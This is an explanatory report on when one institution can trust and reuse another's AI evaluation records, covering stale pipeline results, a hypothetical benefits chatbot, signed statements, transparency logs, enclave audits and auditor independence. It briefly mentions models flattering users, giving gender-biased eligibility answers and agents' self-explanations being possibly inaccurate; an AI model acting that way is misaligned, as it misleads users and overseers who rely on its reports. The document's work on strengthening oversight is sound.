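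Reuse avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but 3.3% of commits kept at least one result whose code or configuration had changed. These stale results were concentrated in 218 pipelines (31%), and the median pipeline had none. Also counting changes to the software environment, such as a new library version, raises the share of commits to 13.2%, though many of those changes may not have mattered.

Incomplete lists were much more common than stale results. In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of stages that ran a Python program omitted at least one of the project's own code files that they depended on. Most of these gaps are usually harmless, because the missing file rarely changes unless a listed file changes too. This may be why developers don't notice them.

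Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then checked 40 of the flagged commits by hand and found a real undeclared input in 36. In 14 of these, the change plausibly altered the result. One of the 14 was a rewritten system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as a new function that nothing used yet. The analysis program had flagged the remaining four commits by mistake. Together with the replay, this suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that a new run would plausibly have changed.

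Among the results that DVC's rule would have reused, evaluation results were stale most often, at 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. The researchers sorted stages by their names and commands, so a stage with "report" in its name counted as evaluation whatever it did. Under a narrower definition that counts only stages that record metrics or plots, 0.9% of all commits had a stale evaluation stage.

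These rates may not apply to companies or public agencies. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub, and most commits are not releases. The code analysis also misses some inputs, such as files that a program finds only while it runs, so the true rates in these projects may be higher.

### Cook County's property valuations

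One of the affected pipelines belongs to a public body, the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses predictive models to help determine the assessed value of every home in the county. Ecosyste.ms' *ccao-data/model-res-avm* reproduces the office's description of its main residential model, which estimates what each property would have sold for in the previous year. An evaluation stage then compares the estimates with actual sales. Among other things, it checks how uniform the valuations are and whether the model treats cheap and expensive homes alike.

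On 24 January 2024, the office corrected one line of the evaluation script. The line should have set a minimum of 1 for estimated values, to deal with zeros and negative numbers, but it set a maximum of 1. A house with an estimated value of $300,000 would have entered the fairness statistics as a house worth $1. The script was not one of the pipeline's declared inputs, so DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction, and a gate that checked only those inputs would have accepted them.

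In the replay, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the office added the scripts to its lists, and none in the next 141. They regard this drop as an independent check on their method, but their program flags only undeclared files, so declaring the scripts would have removed most of the flags anyway. The drop is better evidence that the gap was real, since the office chose to close it. The replay doesn't show that anyone used the wrong statistics, because staff can also run each script on its own, without DVC.

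### Automatic tracking and spot checks

Programmers have long had this problem with build systems, which assemble a program from its source files and reuse earlier work where they can. *A model and framework for reliable build systems* (2012) explains that omitting a single dependency can lead to the reuse of out-of-date results. In *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies*, Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2020) replaced handwritten dependency lists with a system that records the files a program uses as it runs.

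Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested a simpler fix, in which a program reads each stage's code and adds every file that code imports, directly or indirectly.

| Rule | Stages rerun | Commits with a stale result (code or configuration) | Same, with environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
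| Declared inputs, imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared inputs, but rerun everything after a change to an undeclared file | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code removed most of the stale results with very little extra work. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same kind of code analysis to find the stale results, so any input the repair missed would be missed in that search too. The repair also wouldn't detect a change to a model on another company's servers, since no file in the project changes.

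An organisation can also rerun a random sample of the tests it would otherwise reuse. If it reruns a share ρ of them each time, a missing input that affects n releases escapes detection with probability (1 − ρ)^n. With ρ = 10%, this probability is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, after ten releases and falls below 5% after 29. The formula assumes that a rerun always reveals the fault. If a rerun revealed it only 35% of the time, the share of serious cases in the manual check, the probability of missing it over ten releases would be 0.965^10, or about 0.70.

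In the replay, spot checks were much less effective than automatic tracking. Rerunning 10% of reused stages and declaring each missing input when it was found reduced the number of commits with stale results by at most 22%. Switching to automatic tracking after finding the first missing input reduced it by 55%, and using automatic tracking from the start reduced it by 87%. Spot checks are therefore more useful for showing that the lists are unreliable than for repairing them one entry at a time.

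Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun real stages to see whether the stale results were wrong. They sampled 40 events from projects that seemed suitable, but only three gave usable comparisons. The output was the same in two. It had changed in the third, where a project that predicts which customers will leave had added 13 items to its feature list, and DVC would have kept the old data table. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. The failed attempts are more informative for anyone who hopes to repeat someone else's test, because the most common reasons included missing files, missing software packages and errors in the code.

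### A benefits chatbot offered to a second agency

An invented example shows how the conditions might work between two institutions. Larkfield, a benefits agency, has a chatbot that runs on Alder's model Heron 2 and advises people on food and housing benefits. Northgate tested the chatbot on 1 June 2026, and it answered 92% of 400 questions correctly, above Larkfield's pass mark of 90%. On 5 December, the vendor offers the chatbot to Stonebridge, an agency in another state, and includes Northgate's signed record of the test. Stonebridge runs the six checks under its own policy.

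| Condition | Result at Stonebridge |
|---|---|
| Authorised signer | Not met unless Stonebridge adds Northgate to its own list |
| Matching test contract | Not met, because Larkfield accepts results for 365 days and Stonebridge for 180 |
| Matching context | Not met, because the setting and the users differ |
| Matching inputs | Not met, because the system prompt, the benefits manual and the filter differ |
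| Not expired | Not met, because the 180 days ended on 28 November |
| Passed | Met under Larkfield's mark of 90%, but not under Stonebridge's mark of 95% |

Under a strict reading, the record fails almost every requirement. Presenting a record from another deployment is one of the manipulations the full gate is meant to block. Stonebridge could resolve some of the mismatches by changing its own policy, such as by approving Northgate or accepting older results. The pass mark needs separate attention because the contract Mukhopadhyay and Nalla define covers inputs, age and signers but not what counts as a pass. They do suggest storing the decision rule with each measurement, which would let Stonebridge apply its own mark to the 92%.

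The other mismatches concern the system and the people who use it, and Stonebridge can't settle them by rewriting its policy.

Alder hosts Heron 2, so neither agency can compute a digest of the model. The agencies see only its name, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a name may stay the same after a change. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 hosted services every hour for more than four months. On 14 services from the provider Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes, a rate of 2.2 per service per year. Some may have been hardware or software changes that did not affect safety.

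Their method could also help Stonebridge. It sends the model a single letter many times, records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or word fragments, and tests whether the averages have shifted since an earlier date. Checking every hour costs about $0.14 a year at the prices they used. But most services they looked at do not reveal these probabilities, and Northgate would have had to save a set of them on the day of its test.

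The system prompt will almost certainly differ. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) gives the prompt for a chatbot on SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The prompt instructs the model to rely on Indiana's policy manual and to tell users that it does. An agency in another state would have to change both the prompt and the manual, and Northgate's accuracy figure depends on both.

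A prompt that doesn't say which rules apply can lead to wrong advice. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on questions about taxes, benefits and other public rules that didn't name a country. When required to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of answers to questions in English and Chinese rules in 53.3% of answers to questions in Chinese. Stonebridge could face a similar problem if the chatbot fell back on Larkfield's rules or on federal ones.

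The manual could also be the undeclared input in this example. Suppose the prompt reads only "use the attached manual", and the test's contract lists the prompt and the model but not the manual. Stonebridge could then replace the manual without changing the prompt. Every declared input would still match, but the 92% would have been measured on answers drawn from another state's rules.

Stonebridge also plans to use its own filter and connect the chatbot to its case system. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of software. Two kinds hardly changed the average score. The third, which splits a task into parts for separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, probably in part because it often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. As in the CORE-Bench Hard comparison, the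 direction of the effect depended on the model. On a test of whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the third kind lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras did not test content filters, which could have a different effect.

Many of Stonebridge's clients speak a language that Northgate didn't test. How much this matters depends on the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across four languages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four. The four-language score includes English, so the other three languages must average about 0.49. In the government institutes' ten-language exercise, Vij and colleagues found that safety in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English results for both models tested. None of these tests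 measured whether advice on benefits was correct.

The users may differ in other ways too. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading models. With no information about the user, the rating model scored the advice about 5 out of 7. When told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, illness or isolation, it scored the same advice about 3. The researchers did not check these ratings systematically against human judgements, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If Stonebridge serves more people in crisis than Larkfield, it should expect the same answers to carry more risk.

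Language models can give different people different answers to even simple questions about eligibility. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked two models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, identical questions about US benefits after real conversations. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified, although gender had no bearing on eligibility. These models are now old, but the result gives Stonebridge a reason to ask whether people took part in Northgate's test conversations and, if so, who they were.

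A description of the context may be too vague to reveal such differences. If both agencies described their use as "benefits advice for the public", the digests could match even though their users had little in common. A very detailed description, however, would block almost every transfer.

Stonebridge can still use the record. Northgate's list of wrong answers could show which topics are difficult, and the overall score suggests the chatbot can answer most questions when it has the right manual. If Northgate also tested Heron 2 without any prompt or manual, for instance to see whether it would help someone forge documents, Stonebridge could write a rule that the agency's identity doesn't matter for that test. It could then accept the result once it had good reason to think the model was unchanged. It would still need new tests of accuracy with its own manual, and of the finished chatbot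 with its own filter, languages and users.

### From one organisation to two

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla model one organisation that runs its own pipeline, and they did not try to move a record between institutions. They consider faults inside that organisation, such as a buggy planner or a team that certifies its own work. Several of their assumptions are weaker when a second institution receives the record.

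Everyone within an organisation follows the same policy, with the same time limits, mandatory tests and list of signers. Two agencies' policies are unlikely to match exactly on these points unless the agencies write those parts together. Even then, a valid record has no legal effect at the second agency unless the law gives it one.

The model also assumes that authorised testers report what they measured and that nobody has stolen their signing keys. An organisation can supervise its own testers, but Stonebridge may know Northgate only through a vendor trying to make a sale. Signatures and attested execution, in which hardware certifies which program ran, can help with part of this, but they can't make up for badly chosen questions.

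Inside one organisation, the planner can compare every file in the old and new versions, but Stonebridge sees only what the vendor and Alder disclose. It may not learn that a filter has changed, and it can't check whether a list of inputs is complete without seeing the code. The producer would have to run any automatic tracking and include the results in the record.

Spot checks also require access to the system and the test questions. If Stonebridge can't rerun anything, ρ is 0, and the probability of missing the fault is 1 no matter how many releases go by.

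A rule based on similarity would be easier to meet than one based on identical inputs, and the EU has one for general-purpose models. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for that risk to arise, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks (apart from negligible or immaterial increases), and no known difference between the models could materially increase the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

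This rule allows some differences between models, but the developer must know a great deal about both. It must have sufficient insight into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers have this insight into their own models, and into other models only if they have all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. An agency like Stonebridge, with a vendor's report and access to a hosted chatbot, would rarely know enough to make the same comparison.

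## How a recipient can check who made a record and what it covers

Stonebridge received Northgate's record from a vendor that wants to sell it the chatbot. Whether or not the test suits its clients, the agency needs to know that Northgate issued the record, that nobody has changed it since, and which files and questions it covers. Software can check much of this.

### A signed test statement

A digest changes when someone alters a file, but a dishonest vendor could alter the record and send a new digest with it. A digital signature lets the recipient detect this. Northgate keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a signature from the record and the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the record, but only someone with the private key can make a valid signature for an altered record.

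The open-source project in-toto has a format for signed claims about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement identifies its subject by digest and names the type of information that follows. For test results, in-toto provides fields for the outcome, the configuration, a link and the tests passed. Northgate's statement might look like this:

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
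| Subject | Larkfield's chatbot files (prompt, manual and filter), digest 7c1e… |
| Type | Test result |
| Result | Passed |
| Configuration | Digests of the 400 questions and the marking program |
| Link | Web address of the full log |
| Passed tests | Accuracy on benefits questions, pass mark 90% |

Stonebridge computes the digest of the files the vendor supplied and compares it with the statement's subject. It then checks the signature with Northgate's public key, which it should get from Northgate, not the vendor. If the vendor has changed even one character of the statement, the signature check fails. If Stonebridge replaces the manual with its own, the digest no longer matches, so the statement doesn't cover the new version.

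The fields in the example suit software tests that pass or fail, so the 92% would be in the linked log. The signature covers the log's web address but not its contents, so Northgate should list the log as another subject with its own digest. The example also leaves out Heron 2, because Alder hosts the model. A valid signature is a weak test on its own. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate, which checked only signatures, stopped three of nine faults.

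### Transparency logs

Northgate could sign two contradictory statements and show each reader the more convenient one. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without others noticing. Such logs already help expose wrongly issued website certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2022), an early draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposed extending the idea to claims about any physical or digital product.

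The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then combines the digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, represents the whole list. To prove that Northgate's statement is on the list, the operator gives Stonebridge the digests it needs to recompute the root. A list of a million entries requires about 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Outside witnesses keep copies of the root, so the operator can't rewrite old entries or show different lists to different readers.

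A log contains only what people register. If Northgate ran the test five times and registered only the best result, the log would not show the other four runs. An institution could ask evaluators to register a plan before each test, so that recipients could notice any plan without a result.

### How Attestable Audits works

Northgate's signature shows that it endorses the 92% figure, but not that it ran the test. Hardware can provide some evidence that it did. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that contains digests of the software the enclave loaded, and the chip's maker vouches for the signing key.

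Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a benchmark in an enclave without showing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to the auditor or the test data to the developer. It has three steps:

1. Preparation. If the model is too large for the test enclave, the developer has another enclave compress it and publish digests that link the full and compressed versions.
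2. Audit. The auditor has already agreed the test code and data with a regulator. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then send it their files in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to the digests of the model and the test. Both go into a transparency log.
3. Use. A user sends a prompt to an enclave that has confirmed the model's digest against the audit. The answer comes back with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer can take that evidence to a regulator.

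Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

- The attestation identifies the exact model.
- It also identifies the approved version of the test.
- The weights and test data stay secret.
- Outsiders can inspect and rebuild the public software that ran the test.
- Nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- Users can verify that an answer came from the audited model.

Anyone who implements the design should check what the enclave signs at the end of the audit. The text describes an attestation that covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the digests of the model and the test to the signing function. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would leave the score unprotected.

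### What the prototype achieved and cost

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on Amazon Web Services. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and repeated the tests without an enclave.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor (GPU), uncompressed model |
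|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The model's accuracy was 7.5 points lower in the enclave than on the GPU, a larger gap than the six points or so that chance could explain with 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to compression and a shorter limit on the text the model could process. The enclave itself made little difference to the scores. The attested score was therefore genuine but understated the full model's accuracy, and a regulator worried about what the full model could do would need to allow for this.

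By the paper's own prices, running the prototype in an enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7, which is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

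Everyone must also trust the hardware vendor, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from several vendors makes the result harder to fake, but a leak from any one of them exposes the secret files. The enclave releases only one overall result, so a second institution can't re-mark individual answers.

### A pilot with a commercial model

By November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues had used the method on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). They ran the model in a GPU enclave on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute about harmful content in Singapore's context. An earlier pilot in 2024, with UK AISI and Anthropic, had used the small, old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. *Double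 Blind Evals* puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 source on the hardware rather than a measurement from the pilot.

A recipient can make sense of the digests in an attestation because the builders publish the source code so that anyone who rebuilds the software gets an identical file, and therefore the same digest. One honest person who gets a different digest is enough to expose a substitution. The recipient also sends a fresh random number for the enclave to include in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The chip's lowest-level software remains closed, so users have to trust the chip's maker for that part.

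According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the protection. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators depended on the chipmakers not to help Google read the prompts. The prompts were still much better protected than they would have been in Google's ordinary interface, where the company could see them in plain text.

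Stonebridge might not get similar evidence for a hosted model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested execution through its model interface. If Alder's service were like these, Stonebridge could have a strong attestation for a test of Heron 2 but no proof that its own chatbot was using the tested version.

### Unsigned files in the Evaluation Context Protocol

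Some projects have focused on making tests portable and left security for later. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common way to test AI agents built with different software. A test program starts the agent, gives it one step at a time and resets it between scenarios. After each step, the agent returns its visible answer, the tools it used and an explanation of its actions that is safe to show an evaluator. The program can then fail an agent that reached the right answer by using a forbidden tool.

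The current release saves its reports as unsigned JSON and web pages, which Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge anyone in the chain could edit. If Stonebridge received such a report from the vendor, it couldn't tell a real pass from one that somebody had typed in. Digests of the test file, agent version and model names are planned, as are signatures. No evidence yet shows that the protocol finds more faults than checking final answers alone, or that independent versions of it work together.

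Signing would fix only part of the problem. It would authenticate the record of what the agent under test returned, but the agent's explanation could still be inaccurate.

### Grading an auditor's independence

A recipient also needs to know how independent the auditor was. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposed that every audit of an AI agent report three grades from 0 to 3.

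| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | How hard the evidence is to falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
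| 2 | A separate organisation, paid by the audited company | Different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, plus fixed-rule checks that others can repeat | Records from attested execution |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that a dishonest party needs to exploit only the weakest point. Suppose the vendor paid Northgate, which signed and logged its records but used Heron 2 to mark the answers, with the same prompts, tools and hosting as the chatbot. The grades would be 2, 0 and 2, so the audit would get 0 overall. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3 for control, which is generous,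 since a manufacturer usually chooses and pays its own notified body.

Shared components matter because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of reviewers has errors with correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then n reviewers are worth this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five reviewers with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation never brings the total above 1/ρ, or 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. So using models from different companies adds less independence than one might hope.

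### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. In this audit, a company's own team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The figure is not a measurement. It follows from three assumed values:

- The system and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults.
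- 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the system.
- The team reports 60% of the faults that the agent catches.

Shared causes then make the system and the auditing agent both miss the same 9% of all faults. To miss 10% in total, each must also independently miss about 1.1% of the remaining faults. Both therefore miss 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 9.01%, of all faults. The audit only matters for the 10% that the system missed, and the auditing agent catches 9.9% of those. With a 60% reporting rate, it catches and reports 5.9% of the faults the system missed.

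With other plausible values for the shared causes and the reporting rate, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out faults that the human team would find by its own testing. It illustrates why a second copy of the same AI model makes a poor auditor, but it doesn't estimate the detection rate of real audits.

The same model shows a weakness in the lowest-grade rule. An internal team with different components and attested records gets grade 1 because of who controls it, yet it finds and reports at least 51.6% of every type of fault considered. An audit with grade 2 on all three counts finds and reports only 45.8% of some types. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and want auditors to publish all three grades, and a second institution should look at those.

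### Declared scope

A record can be authentic, intact and produced by an independent auditor, and still cover less than its reader thinks. For example, the verification company Certisyn collected digests of the content at 3,413 public web addresses, but had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. At 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own reading limit. Each digest was correct for the bytes the software had read, and Certisyn could have signed and logged it. But a reader who took it as a digest of the whole file would have been wrong, and stronger signatures would not have prevented that mistake.

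In response, Ghanem and Al-Bander added a declared scope to their proposal. For each important record, the auditor states whether the observation finished, what population it covered, and what was left out and why. They keep the scope separate from the three grades because whether a record is complete doesn't show whether it is authentic. Without a declared scope, a record supports conclusions only about the part that the auditor observed.

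The same omission could change Northgate's result of 92%, which is 368 correct answers out of 400. Suppose Northgate had started with 450 questions and the chatbot had timed out on 50. Counting all 50 as wrong would make its accuracy 81.8%, and counting them all as right would make it 92.9%. Larkfield's pass mark is 90%, so the missing questions could decide whether the chatbot passes.

*The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)*, by Hillier (2026) of Certisyn, turns the idea into rules that software can check. Under this draft, Northgate would have to list each of the 50 questions with a reason from a fixed set, such as "failed" or "resource_exhausted". The number of eligible questions must equal the number examined plus the number listed. Northgate couldn't mark the test as complete, and it would have to explain where the total of 450 came from. If it reported finding no dangerous advice,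 it would have to name the set of questions that finding covers.

These rules can reveal omissions but not false statements, and Hillier states that a conforming document may be entirely false. The draft is an individual proposal, and all three programs that implement it are Hillier's own. Certisyn (2026) has filed an intellectual-property disclosure on the part about withheld results, so anyone planning to adopt the format should check the licence terms. An evaluator can state its scope in plain words without using the format.

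### Does cryptography create trust?

These tools can show where a record came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the test was the right one or that the person who signed it was competent. A careless laboratory's signature is just as valid as a good one's. To trust another institution's results, recipients therefore still need accreditation or their own enquiries as evidence of competence, although supporters sometimes present the tools as a way to establish that trust.

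*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that a public agency using a model to help assess grant applications keep a signed, timestamped bundle containing the output and digests of the application, the model and the scoring rules. An appeals board could verify the chip maker's signature, compare the software's digest with an approved list and check that the attestation was fresh. The board would then have good evidence of which model and rules the agency had used, but Bicakci points out that the score could still be unfair.

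*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular safety filter ran before an AI agent replied. The system detected every simulated change to the filter's code, the attestation and the reply, and a user can check a proof in about five milliseconds. But the filter itself made mistakes, so Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a valid proof as proof of safety.

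Keeping the questions secret can make it harder to judge whether a test was suitable. In Attestable Audits, the auditor agrees on the questions with one regulator. A regulator in another country would receive a digest of questions it had never read. It could use the digest to confirm that two models had been given the same test, but it would need the questions, or at least a detailed description of them, to know whether the test addressed its own concerns.

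Institutions repeat tests for several reasons, and cryptography removes some of them. A recipient may suspect that a vendor edited the result, that the developer supplied a different model for the test, or that the developer had seen the questions beforehand. An attested test on private questions largely resolves the first two doubts and keeps the questions from leaking during the test itself. The recipient can then spend its money on finding out whether the result applies to its own case.

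How much work a better-protected record saves depends on what the recipient wants to know. It would save Stonebridge very little, because the agency still needs new tests of its own version. A government institute interested only in Heron 2 itself might need no new tests, provided it had seen the questions and considered them suitable.

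## Where outside AI evaluations are already used, and what limits their use

Outside organisations already test AI systems for developers, assess products for the companies that sell or use them, and advise governments. Public accounts of this work usually name the tester, but seldom a regulator, certifier or buyer that based a decision on a test done for someone else. US agencies reuse FedRAMP security packages, but not as evidence of how a model behaves.

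### BSI's three assessment schemes

The British certification body BSI announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them as covering high-risk biometric systems, applications built on language models, and how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product.

BSI's biometric service follows the EU AI Act's Annex VII procedure and covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them into certain categories or infer their emotions. BSI says a successful assessment leads to an EU certificate for the technical documentation, but it can't issue one until an authority designates it as a notified body. For now, the service is a pilot that prepares clients for certification. Clients can find and fix problems before the requirements take effect in December 2027, but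 a favourable pilot result does not allow them to put their systems on the EU market.

The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess the same kinds of biometric system, but by October DEKRA had not announced a designation either. Its certificates would have legal effect under the Act only if it were designated.

BSI's scheme for language-model applications covers chatbots, summarising tools and systems that look up documents before they answer. BSI tests the finished application, including the client's own data, prompts and filters, and can measure correctness, consistency with the facts and toxic language. If Larkfield, the invented benefits agency, had ordered such a test, the report would describe its chatbot far better than a benchmark score for Heron 2, but Stonebridge would find the report harder to reuse than the score.

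Under its risk-management scheme, BSI compares a product's controls with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A successful client receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to a BSI mark. A second institution would need to see the report as well as the certificate.

BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. This is evidence of demand for outside opinions, which BSI sells. Biometric Update names no buyer, insurer or regulator that has relied on a report from the new schemes, which were less than two months old in early December.

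### The EU's plan to score outside evaluators

The AI Office expects outside evaluators to help assess general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks to society from the most capable models. It has proposed scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026, where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. The AI Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October.

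Under the proposal, evaluators should understand the hazard and how to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally liked the idea but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

A published score could save other authorities some work. A regulator in Tokyo that received a report from a highly scored evaluator would know that the AI Office thought the evaluator competent, but it would still have to judge the test. Even in the EU, a good score would not settle whether a provider complies with the Act, because the AI Office still decides that.

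Independence from "operational influence" will be especially hard to score, because evaluators usually need the developer's help to access an unreleased model or internal data.

### Evaluations that developers have used

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, assesses advanced AI systems and the companies that build them. Its work includes some of the clearest public examples of outside evaluations and what happened after them.

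METR (2026) reviewed the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In May, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had inferred too much from a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August edition, with access to a private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

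Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based the statement on its own expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, so the timing alone doesn't show that METR's review changed the decision.

In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on how OpenAI should test gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up (METR, *Updates*).

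| Record | Producer | User | Decision | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot assessment of a biometric system | BSI | The client | Whether it is ready to apply for EU certification | None until BSI is a notified body |
| Test of a language-model application | BSI | The client, and perhaps its customers | Whether to deploy, improve or buy the application | None by itself |
| Outside evaluation of a model with systemic risk | An external evaluator | The developer and the AI Office | Whether the developer has met its duties | Evidence only |
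| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | METR | Anthropic and the public | No decision clearly traceable to it | None |
| Review of the gpt-oss tests | METR | OpenAI | How to carry out its own tests | None |

In these cases, outsiders can't trace any decision by a regulator, certifier or purchaser to an AI evaluation made for another institution. Assessors may have relied on such evaluations in decisions documented only in confidential files. If so, other institutions can't learn which parts of an evaluation record were useful or how much retesting those parts saved.

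### What US proposals would require

US lawmakers have proposed requiring outside assessment by law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces the main federal proposal to a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. They later split it into separate bills, and Obernolte introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Neither version had become law by early December.

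The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for two kinds of outside review. A large developer would hire a third party every year to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months.

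Several institutions would receive an IVO's work:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.
3. The US Attorney General receives the redacted copy and can ask for the full one. State attorneys general can also opt in to receive reports.
4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
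5. The Secretary decides whether to restrict or suspend the model, and must make a separate written finding to do so.

This arrangement deliberately allows evidence to be reused. A state attorney general could use a report that a developer commissioned to satisfy a federal duty, but would still have to bring and prove a case. The Secretary likewise keeps the final decision.

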